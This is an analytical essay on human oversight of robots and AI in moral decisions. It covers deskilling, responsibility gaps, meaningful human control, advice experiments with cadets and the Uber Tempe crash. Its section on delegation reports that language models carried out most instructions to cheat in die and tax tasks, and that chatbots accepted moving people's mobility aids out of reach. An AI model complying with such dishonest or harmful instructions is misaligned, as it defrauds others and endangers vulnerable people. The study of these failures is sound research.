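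Vallor argues that keeping a human on the loop does not remove the risk. Vetoing a machine's decisions takes a narrower set of skills than making them, particularly if the operator has a fraction of a second for each and supervises dozens or hundreds of robots. A supervisor must also have practised making similar decisions to judge someone else's well, so human oversight may depend on experience that people can no longer get once machines make those decisions.

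The patrol robot shows how this could happen. In the month when it flagged 180 of 2,000 visitors, a guard working without it would have assessed all 2,000. The reviewer practises on 91% fewer people and never sees the unflagged visitors for comparison. A guard who worked at the gate for ten years before the robot arrived may review its flags well, but a successor who has only worked with the robot may not, and the company might not notice until its experienced guards retire.

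Some philosophers expect people to gain moral skills as well as lose them. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, which outlines a research project on moral automation, suggests that such automation will free people for the most demanding parts of their personal relationships. Vallor agrees that computers have moved many office workers from filing to harder tasks, and she thinks whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. But if expertise requires practice in similar decisions, becoming a better friend won't teach a guard when to stop a stranger. The prospect of other moral work is therefore a better answer to Danaher than to Vallor.

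A second objection is that soldiers already decide too fast for much moral reflection. Vallor replies that experts can see the right course quickly because they have practised. She argues that without such people somewhere in the chain of command, an operation could end in moral catastrophe. She doubts that the engineers who program the weapons could supply the missing skill. Textbooks don't teach it, and simulators probably lack the gravity of real decisions.

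Vallor would limit automation to tasks in which human judgement consistently and gravely fails. For other tasks, she suggests using AI to point out morally important facts or to give people feedback on their own decisions. At the gate, software could show the guard that a visitor has a valid pass, leave the decision to the guard, and report each month whom the guard had stopped. Vallor argues from a theory of expertise and does not measure anyone's moral skill, so an employer can't learn from her paper how fast the skill fades or whether 180 cases a month would be enough to maintain it.

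### Acts that no one can answer for

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives the best-known argument that robots could create them. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

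- The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they could neither predict nor control the choices of a machine that learns from experience.
- The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose its target.
- The machine itself is not a fit object of punishment, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one can fairly answer for the deaths they cause. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

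The argument applies only to highly autonomous machines. Sparrow treats the weapons of his time like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for shells that land off target. A security company that sends out a patrol robot is responsible for its errors in much the same way.

Sparrow also accepts that requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts that armies would keep the requirement, because combat is getting faster, enemies can attack the communication links, and a force that needs approval would be at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. Even while armies require approval, it may not solve the problem. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose screens mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether a pilot is responsible for an attack based on a wrong label. A guard who receives a blurred picture and the word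 "suspicious" depends on the software in the same way.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The head of the security company, for example, could sign for every robot it sends out. Sparrow's concern about the officer was that it is unfair to blame someone for acts beyond their control, and the blame is less unfair if that person agreed to accept it. But the signature only establishes who will answer for a wrongful stop, and doesn't ensure that anyone uses moral judgement when the robot blocks a particular visitor's way.

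### A human judgement for the person affected

Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. He thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility, we treat them like vermin. The dignity argument goes further because it gives people facing a grave decision a claim to a human judgement, not just to someone who will answer for it later.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on robots that select and attack targets by themselves. He argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro insists on a human decision close to the time of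 each attack.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, extends the argument to decisions by judges and doctors, who usually have more time than soldiers and have duties to particular people:

1. All people are entitled to recognition respect, the respect that we owe one another simply as human moral agents.
2. When a decision is grave, this requires that someone who appreciates what it means for this particular person's life make the decision and stand behind it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
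3. AI cannot bear the moral weight, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving a grave decision to AI therefore fails to respect the person, even if the decision is right.

This objection would remain even if engineers removed all bias from the system. Perfectly fair software might give a defendant the same sentence a good judge would, but nobody would have faced what it meant for that defendant. Susienka thinks that the people who hand over such decisions are also worse off, because they lose their sense of responsibility for their society and occasions to ask whether its laws are just. For example, a judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person has a reason to question the law behind it.

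Susienka doubts that letting a person override the AI would be enough. Reviewers are under pressure to agree with it, and they are further removed from the people affected. They may also become what Madeleine Elish calls moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones. A brief stop at a gate probably isn't one of them, but the argument is stronger if a flag can lead to an arrest or if the robot can injure someone.

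Critics can answer that human decisions are often thoughtless or cruel. Heyns himself acknowledged in his 2013 report to the United Nations that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger or prejudice. His claim about prejudice now looks too optimistic, because Hundt and colleagues and Azeem and colleagues later found stereotypes in robots' choices. But the critics have a point about people, since a judge in Kentucky who sets bail after a few minutes on the phone hardly bears the moral weight of the decision.

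A defender of the dignity argument can say that a careless judge neglects a duty that a better judge would fulfil, whereas software can't fulfil it at all. That is a reason to demand better judges, but it does little for a defendant who gets a careless one. Susienka grants that people with experience of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she would let them have one. This concession suggests that people may claim or decline a human decision, and that dignity doesn't require one in every case.

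A further problem with the argument about weapons is that armies already kill from a distance with missiles and shells. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow admits that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just an officer's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference in this respect between autonomous weapons and those armies already accept.

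### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Requiring human approval may also lead to more deaths. Suppose that attacks approved by people wrongly kill ten civilians for every 1,000 targets, and that autonomous attacks would kill six. Requiring approval would then result in four more civilian deaths per 1,000 targets. Heyns's report raises the possibility that states could even be obliged to use robots that followed the laws of war better than soldiers do, much as some human rights groups argue that armies should use precise bombs where they have them.

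The report also contains the reply that robots make war less damaging for the side that owns them, so governments may go to war more often. If robots cut the deaths in a war from 1,000 to 600 but a government then fights two wars instead of one, total deaths rise to 1,200. This reply does not apply well to hospitals or apartment gates, where more accurate machines would not obviously increase the number of harmful decisions.

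Vallor accepts that any moral assessment must count the civilians saved, and Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. Both say that something of value is lost even then. But neither offers a way to weigh that loss against lives, so people who accept every premise of the dignity argument can still disagree. For example, someone could think that a fair human hearing is worth a slightly higher risk of a wrongful stop at the gate, but not a higher risk of dying in hospital.

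### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is an attempt to say what a person's involvement must achieve. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on a definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The theory requires that whatever produces the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may fail the first requirement, because they may see good reason to run outside and help an injured neighbour yet be unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two requirements into conditions for a whole system, including its machines and its human operators.

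The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For the patrol robot and its guard, this means roughly that:

- if there were good reason to stop a visitor, the system would stop them;
- if there were no good reason, it would let them pass.

Both statements must hold across a wide range of circumstances, including unusual ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A patrol robot that reacts to late arrivals could fail in the same way. It might work well if intruders come at night and guests by day, but it would flag a nurse who visits her mother after a late shift.

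A guard who finds the nurse on the visitor list and waves her through restores tracking in her case, but can't do so for an intruder the robot never flags. Changing the surroundings can also help. For example, planners can give self-driving cars a separate lane so that they never encounter cyclists. A gate that opens to residents' key cards would mean the robot doesn't have to judge residents at all.

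The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the robot's engineers know that it overreacts to late arrivals but assume that the guard will catch the mistakes. The guard accepts responsibility for every stop but believes that a flag means the robot has recognised a known burglar. Neither the engineers nor the guard satisfies the condition. The company could fix this by teaching the guard what triggers a flag.

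Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible.

These conditions don't always require a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's view that someone must decide on each attack, because the relevant reasons may belong to designers, commanders or lawmakers. Still, they thought the robots of 2018 would fail the conditions if left to launch attacks unsupervised in a changing environment. In principle, a well-designed patrol robot with a well-informed manager could meet both conditions without a guard. That would largely answer Sparrow, but the people at the gate would still not receive the individual human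 judgement that grave decisions require under the dignity argument.

Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee fairness. If a property manager deliberately sets the robot to keep group A out, the robot responds to the manager's reasons, and the manager understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The manager therefore has meaningful control, which makes them clearly to blame for the discrimination. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result, and discuss a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon.

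### What the guard would need

If the company does rely on a guard, the arguments imply that the guard must have at least five things:

| The guard needs | What this means at the gate | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing what triggers a flag and how often flags are wrong | The guard becomes Danaher's rubber stamp |
| Time | Being able to look at the picture and check the visitor list before anyone is stopped | The veto exists only on paper |
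| Real alternatives | Being able to speak to the visitor, call the resident or let the visitor pass | The guard just presses a button when a light comes on |
| Authority to refuse | Being able to reject a flag without asking permission or risking a penalty | Pressure to agree decides the case, as Susienka fears |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Being willing to let someone through who has forgotten their pass but is bringing medicine to a sick resident | The system fails to track what matters |

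Even full authority to override a robot does not make up for a supervisor's lack of time or information. Heyns's report notes that a supervisor with the power to override is in practice out of the loop if the robot decides in nanoseconds or the supervisor can't access the information behind its decision.

Vallor's argument adds practice to the list, because a new guard could have everything in the table on the first day and still judge badly. To keep guards in practice, the company might have them regularly work the gate without the robot's flags, but this would lose some of the labour saving that made the robot attractive.

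### The visitor's say

These requirements all concern the guard, not the visitor who gets stopped. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the operator and neglecting whether the people affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper is mainly about choices that shape a life, such as a career, but its criticism also applies to the gate. If the robot tells a visitor to show a pass or leave, the visitor appears to have a choice, but someone else has already set the options.

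Computer scientists have studied a remedy called recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing something within one's control. The nurse might learn that the robot would not have flagged her before ten o'clock, but that doesn't help if she works until eleven. Even if she could come earlier, she would be adapting to the robot's rule without any chance to argue that the hour of her visit shouldn't count against her. The paper warns that disadvantaged people are the least able to bear the consequences when such systems misdirect them.

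The visitor's moral agency depends on being able to give reasons and get an answer. Sparrow similarly writes that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. A stopped visitor would need to know that the robot had flagged them, who confirmed the flag and on what grounds, and would need a chance to reply before the guard decides. Heyns points out in his report that robots can leave a digital trail, which may make their actions easier to examine than a soldier's. But visitors can't use a trail they can't see, and it may show a score without a reason they could dispute. Giving the guard plenty of time and full authority doesn't solve this either, because the guard can still refuse to listen.

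## What experiments show about moral judgement alongside robots and AI

If Danaher and Vallor are right, people should exercise less moral judgement when machines share their decisions. Psychologists have begun to test parts of this prediction, mostly with military cadets, online volunteers and invented dilemmas. They cannot observe moral agency directly, so they measure what people choose, how responsible they say they feel, and how much time seems to them to pass between their actions and the effects, all of which ought to change if moral agency weakens.

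### Three measures and what they miss

The simplest method is to record a person's moral choice, give them advice and ask again. If the answer changes, the advice probably had some influence, though some people change their answer merely because someone asks twice. The change also doesn't show why the person followed the advice. A guard who lets a visitor go on a robot's advice may have recognised a good point or may just have given in. Nor does the change have to concern morality. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people mainly changed their minds about which symbol a picture had carried, which is a question of fact.

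Researchers can also ask people how responsible they feel, but some will give whatever answer sounds respectable, and wording can affect such judgements. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment in which people assigned responsibility for a harm differently depending on whether the text said that "Dr. AI" had advised someone or that someone had used an AI system for advice. A low rating may also be accurate, since a guard who decides together with a robot has some reason to claim only part of the responsibility for the decision.

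A less direct measure relies on a quirk of time perception called intentional binding. When people cause something on purpose, the interval between the act and its effect seems shorter to them than when they are passive. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, measured it in three steps:

1. The participant presses a key to confirm a decision.
2. A tone sounds 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later.
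3. The participant estimates the interval on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds.

binding score = 500 − average estimated interval

The 500 is the average of the three real intervals. Someone whose estimates average 350 milliseconds scores 150, and someone whose estimates average 400 scores 100. Researchers interpret the higher score as a stronger sense of agency. The method's main attraction is that participants can't easily adjust their estimates to look good. But the score describes how someone experiences a key press and a tone, so it doesn't measure how carefully they judged.

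### Drone operators with an AI adviser

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* was a pilot study in which 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. A grid on the screen showed groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In some trials they could attack the enemy without risk to allies. In the moral trials, an attack would kill the enemy but might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability between 10% and 50% that depended on how close they were. With 20 allies at a 40% risk, an attack would kill 0.4 × 20 = 8 allies on average, more than the five who would die if the cadets held fire. Attacking was the less deadly choice with 30 allies at a 10% risk, because it would kill an average of 3.

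The cadets completed the task with three kinds of support. The first was a visual aid that showed which allies were within range of an attack. The other two added a risk scale or a yes-or-no recommendation to that aid.

| | Visual aid only | With risk scale | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices with the lowest expected losses, all trials | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Reported responsibility, from −100 to 100 | 84 | 72 | 59 |

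Reported responsibility fell by 25 points from the first column to the last, while the quality of the choices hardly changed. The type of support also had no significant effect on how often the cadets attacked or on their binding scores. People can evidently feel less responsible without behaving very differently.

Binding scores averaged 119 milliseconds in the moral trials and about 146 in the others, which suggests a weaker sense of agency when lives were at stake. Salatino and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they found that their program didn't guarantee equal numbers of short, medium and long intervals in each type of trial. If a cadet's 15 moral trials in one block had four short intervals and six long ones instead of five of each, the actual average interval would rise from 500 to 540 milliseconds, and the cadet's estimates would probably rise with it. Such imbalances should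 mostly cancel out over many cadets and blocks, so this flaw may not explain the whole difference. The task also gave the cadets little to feel responsible for, since they saw grey squares and never learned how many people had died.

The team's later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), again had cadets act as drone operators in a mix of morally difficult trials and two types of trial that posed no moral conflict. This time the cadets completed one block without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. But their implicit sense of agency, measured by binding, was higher in the morally difficult trials, the opposite of the pilot's result.

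Both results for the moral trials compare hard decisions with easy ones, so neither measures how AI affects the sense of agency. The evidence from binding on the effect of the machine itself is mixed. The pilot found no effect, but Salatino and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulator study in which binding weakened as automation increased.

The drop in reported responsibility is more consistent. In a further experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers rated their responsibility at 75 on average without AI and 69 with it, a small drop on a 200-point scale. They attacked in 60% of the moral trials, and the only significant effect on attacks that the paper reports is from the type of trial. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research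 shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar split between conscious and unconscious measures. People who worked beside a virtual agent felt less responsible for the outcome, yet their brain activity indicated they were tracking their own actions more closely.

These findings fit Susienka's worry that people who hand decisions to machines lose their sense of responsibility, but they don't show that the cadets judged less carefully. In the pilot, cadets took about twice as long on moral trials as on trials where they could attack safely, and the level of support did not significantly change how long they spent on the moral trials. If they had stopped deliberating, they would presumably have answered faster once the machine made a recommendation.

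### Three months with a robot colleague

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested 62 American cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a military strategy course, whereas the Belgian cadets had no history with their AI. The researchers had randomly assigned 41 of the Americans to a humanoid robot and 21 to a person. Both kinds of adviser helped with the same tasks, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

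At the end, each cadet faced an invented war and chose among five options. These ranged from letting all the soldiers die to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to letting all the civilians die to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million. The three options in between divided the deaths between the two groups. After the cadet made a first choice, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

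| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 (48.8%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Overall, 28 of the 30 cadets (93%) who changed their choice once changed it again. The robot and the person look equally persuasive, but the groups were small, so by a standard calculation the true difference in the first row could be up to about 26 percentage points in either direction.

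Of the 30 cadets who changed after the first advice, 16 ended with their original choice. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having adopted a lasting change, which gives the first advice too much credit. Only one of all 62 cadets finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 must have moved past their original answer and ended up more protective of civilians. Their final choices may reflect little more than which advice came last. Every cadet received the advice in the same order and answered the final question minutes after the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen a week later.

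The experiment also had no control group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets might have shifted their answers anyway after more thought, although it is unlikely that so many would have shifted first one way and then the other.

### Giving in or listening to reasons

A cadet who changes a life-and-death choice twice in one sitting seems to have weak convictions, but a moral agent should also be able to learn from others. If a colleague tells the guard at the gate that a flagged visitor is probably lost and frightened, the guard would show poor judgement by ignoring this out of pride. A change of mind should be judged by whether the person responded to the reasons or only to being advised.

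The cadets' explanations support the first reading. The cadets wrote about the number of lives, the innocence of civilians and the duty of soldiers who had signed up to fight. No more than 8% of the explanations at either stage amounted to saying that the cadet was following the adviser's orders. Some cadets moved only part of the way towards the adviser's recommendation. One accepted the aim of fewer deaths but did not choose the option that killed only civilians, because choosing it "would make me a monster". Several who worked with the robot said they did not trust a computer's morals.

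Explanations written after a choice can be rationalisations, though. The advice added no new facts, since the screen had shown the approximate deaths for each option from the start. Moral arguments often work without new facts, by drawing attention to something a person had underrated. But when the adviser reversed its recommendation, nearly everyone who had changed their choice the first time changed it back. A cadet persuaded that the total number of deaths mattered most should have questioned the reversal. It is equally possible that these cadets had never been comfortable with sacrificing civilians and welcomed permission to return to their first view. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it never varied the quality of the reasons.

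Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, come closer to doing this, because their advisers gave a verdict without any argument. In three online experiments, they analysed the answers of 1,593 Americans to dilemmas between friendship and duty. In one dilemma, a recruiter has to choose between a friend and a stranger better suited to the job, and an adviser says either that hiring the friend is acceptable or that it is unacceptable. The other dilemmas concerned a place on a kidney waiting list and a raid on one of two suspicious firms. The researchers varied who or what gave the advice.

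| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told this was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told this was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |

Participants ignored moral advice from a convicted criminal, but not from an algorithm described as imitating convicted criminals. The algorithm's advice moved their decisions by 21 percentage points, even though they had been told exactly why they might distrust it. If they had been weighing reasons, the source should have mattered more, because it was the only thing they could assess.

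The comparison between the criminal and the algorithm is somewhat weaker than it looks. Krügel and colleagues tested the algorithm first and the human criminal afterwards, so participants were not randomly assigned to an adviser, and the group advised by the criminal contained many more men. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for sex and other characteristics. Participants may also have thought that an algorithm built on many convicts' judgements would average out one person's bad character.

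"Zombies" is a harsh word for these people, since even in the last row the difference suggests that around four in five would have made the same choice whichever advice they received. About three-quarters said afterwards that they would have judged the same way without advice, while more than half thought that most other participants would not have. Krügel and colleagues see a potential for self-deception in this. But if advice changed the final decision of only 11 to 21 in every 100 people, most of the three-quarters who denied being influenced may have been right, and their mistake was to underestimate everyone else. Krügel and colleagues are still right to warn that a human reviewer who trusts the algorithm too readily can make everyone feel better about a decision without making it safer.

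*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice influences people even when it comes without reasons. But in a dissertation by Wolff, the effect depended on the advice. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect moral rules made people more likely to do so, but advice to maximise the number of lives saved had little effect. People who simply obeyed would have followed both. In a second study, on everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice influenced people.

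Wolff, like Tossell and Krügel, found that people took moral advice from AI about as readily as from other people. This makes it hard to argue that AI advice weakens moral judgement more than human advice does. But a guard might get a colleague's advice on one visitor in fifty and a robot's on every visitor it flags. If both sources are equally persuasive, the one that gives advice more often will influence more of the guard's decisions.

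### People who delegate

In all of these experiments, a person received advice and then decided. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who tell a machine what to do and leave it to act. The project consisted of 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants (Rahwan, 2025, *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*).

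The basic task was to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple computer program to report for them, in one of three ways. These are the shares who were completely honest, which were nearly the same in two separate experiments:

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
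|---|---|
| Entered each roll personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how plainly people have to state what they want. A participant who cheats by writing rules must specify that a 2 should become a 6. With the dial, the participant only expresses an interest in profit and leaves the program to work out the lie.

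The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. People who chose a middle setting as a vague compromise were therefore counted as cheats, along with those who turned the dial all the way to profit. Someone who chose a setting at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so the effect is not just a product of this classification, but the classification may exaggerate the last step in the table.

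When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about three-quarters asked for honesty, a similar share to that with written rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant in the die task, and only slightly more in a second task about declaring income for tax. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced these, so the compliance rates may not describe current systems. The honesty rates in the table don't depend on these models, because a simple program did the reporting.

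These results concern delegators, who set a machine's aim before it acts and may gain from its misconduct, rather than reviewers, who accept or reject a particular proposal. At the apartment complex, the delegator is the manager who configures the patrol robot. A manager who would never write "stop more people from group A" might still choose a setting such as "minimise thefts" and leave the robot to find that rule. The manager has then avoided a moral choice before any guard has made a careless decision. Asking the manager to spell out the rules might protect moral agency more than giving the guard another approval button.

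In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked participants to divide $10 between themselves and a stranger, with the option of having ChatGPT carry out the transfer. About 35% used ChatGPT even though it took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. Generous people were also more likely to use it than selfish ones, presumably because they had more guilt to avoid. Since participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, the lower gifts might partly reflect differences between those who used it and those who didn't.

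Reviewers can face the same temptation if a machine's misconduct benefits them. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) reports that people who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead, and it suggests reversing the roles so that the person decides and the machine checks the decision. A guard does not gain as directly from a wrongful stop, but one whose employer rewards a high number of stops would have a reason not to correct the robot's excess flags.

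### When the robot's question weakens a norm

*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) identifies a moral risk in having a robot ask a person when it is uncertain, though the worst outcome might seem to be an unnecessary question.

Suppose an angry visitor tells the hospital robot to take away a patient's walking frame, and there are two frames in the room. Many dialogue systems produce a clarifying question as soon as they detect that a command could refer to more than one thing, so the robot would ask whether the visitor means the grey frame or the blue one. It would ask this without having checked whether taking either frame would be wrong, because the software that resolves the ambiguity runs before any moral reasoning. The question also implies that the robot will carry out the command once it knows which frame to take.

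In their experiments, Jackson and Williams found that such questions gave people a false impression of what the robot was willing to do. The questions also weakened people's perception of the moral norm in that situation, so the forbidden act seemed more acceptable. This could happen even if the robot would have refused in the end. The experiments measured an effect in the immediate context and don't show that anyone's moral standards fell in general.

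The finding matters for human-in-the-loop design because the damage comes from the robot consulting a person. Under KnowNo, the robot would ask which frame to take if both actions passed the threshold. Unless the engineers include refusing a wrongful command among the options, the person will see a choice between two ways of carrying it out. Lowering the threshold to make the robot more cautious would then produce more of these questions.

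In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Jackson and Williams propose that the robot reason morally about every possible meaning of a command before responding. In the hospital, it would consider taking the grey frame or the blue one, find both wrong, and object instead of asking. This helps only if the robot can recognise that an action is wrong. All four chatbots that Azeem and colleagues tested accepted a task of moving people's mobility aids out of reach, so a robot relying on one of them might still ask which colour. Jackson and Williams add that other parts of a robot's language software may also bypass its moral reasoning, and that a robot may imply something objectionable even when every part works as intended.

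### From a single session to a working life

Vallor's claim that people lose moral skill without practice concerns years of work, but the experiments above mostly lasted minutes or hours. They show that machines can influence a moral choice, reduce the responsibility people report and make a wrongful act seem more acceptable for the moment. A guard might show all of these effects during a shift and recover by the next morning.

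The study by Tossell and colleagues is a partial exception because it lasted three months, but it recorded every moral choice after those months had ended. Without a test at the start, nobody can tell whether the cadets had become easier to influence, harder to influence or neither. Comparing the cadets who had robot advisers with those who had human advisers can't show this either, because both groups had worked with an adviser throughout. Tossell and colleagues call for longitudinal studies that give people advice on many dilemmas over time, to find out whether they eventually adopt an adviser's moral outlook.

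The evidence that skills fade is better for other skills than for moral judgement. Lo Bue and colleagues list skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems and cite research on airline pilots, whose fine control in manual flying deteriorates when automation does most of the flying. Moral judgement could fade too if, as Vallor thinks, it depends on practice. But pilots can practise flying an airliner only at work or in a simulator, while a guard also makes moral choices at home, among friends and on the bus. Vallor and her critics disagree about whether those choices maintain the ability to judge strangers at a gate.

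The effects that the experiments did find could start a gradual decline. A guard who feels less responsible might examine flags less carefully, get less practice and become more dependent on the robot. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. In the Belgian pilot, cadets felt less responsible but chose about as well as before, so it is uncertain whether feeling less responsible makes people less careful. There is also some sign that people do not delegate whenever they can. After trying both delegating a task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in two of the main studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future. Danaher's forecast requires people to let machines take over, and most of these participants preferred not to, though entering die rolls is a much smaller burden than guarding a gate all night.

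A direct test would have to begin before the robot arrives. A security company with many sites could measure how well its guards distinguish visitors who should be stopped from those who should not, using recorded visits whose background the researchers know. It would then randomly assign some sites to use the robot and others to work without it. A year later, all the guards would judge a new set of visits without the robot. If those who had worked with it had fallen behind the others, and were still behind after a few weeks without it, that would support Vallor's argument. The company should test newly hired guards separately, because her argument applies most strongly to people who never had the chance to learn the skill.

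## Approval under time pressure and blame after harm

A guard with sound moral judgement still needs time to use it, a manageable caseload, and the authority to act on the result. Two cases in which people died show how little a human check may add without these. In the first, a self-driving test car with a safety driver on board hit a pedestrian. The driver was on the loop, because the car acted unless she intervened. In the second, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved people as bombing targets after checks that lasted seconds. They were in the loop, because a strike needed their approval. The car was a robot, but the Israeli system, Lavender, is software that analyses data about people and controls no weapon.

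### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

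| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
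| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions showed that she was walking towards the car's lane, but the software usually treated an object without earlier positions as stationary.

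The software also assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict that someone would cross, but only from their observed movement and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Programming it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave the operator no signal that the delay had begun. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded when she was less than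 four metres away, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for anyone to react and stop the car. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

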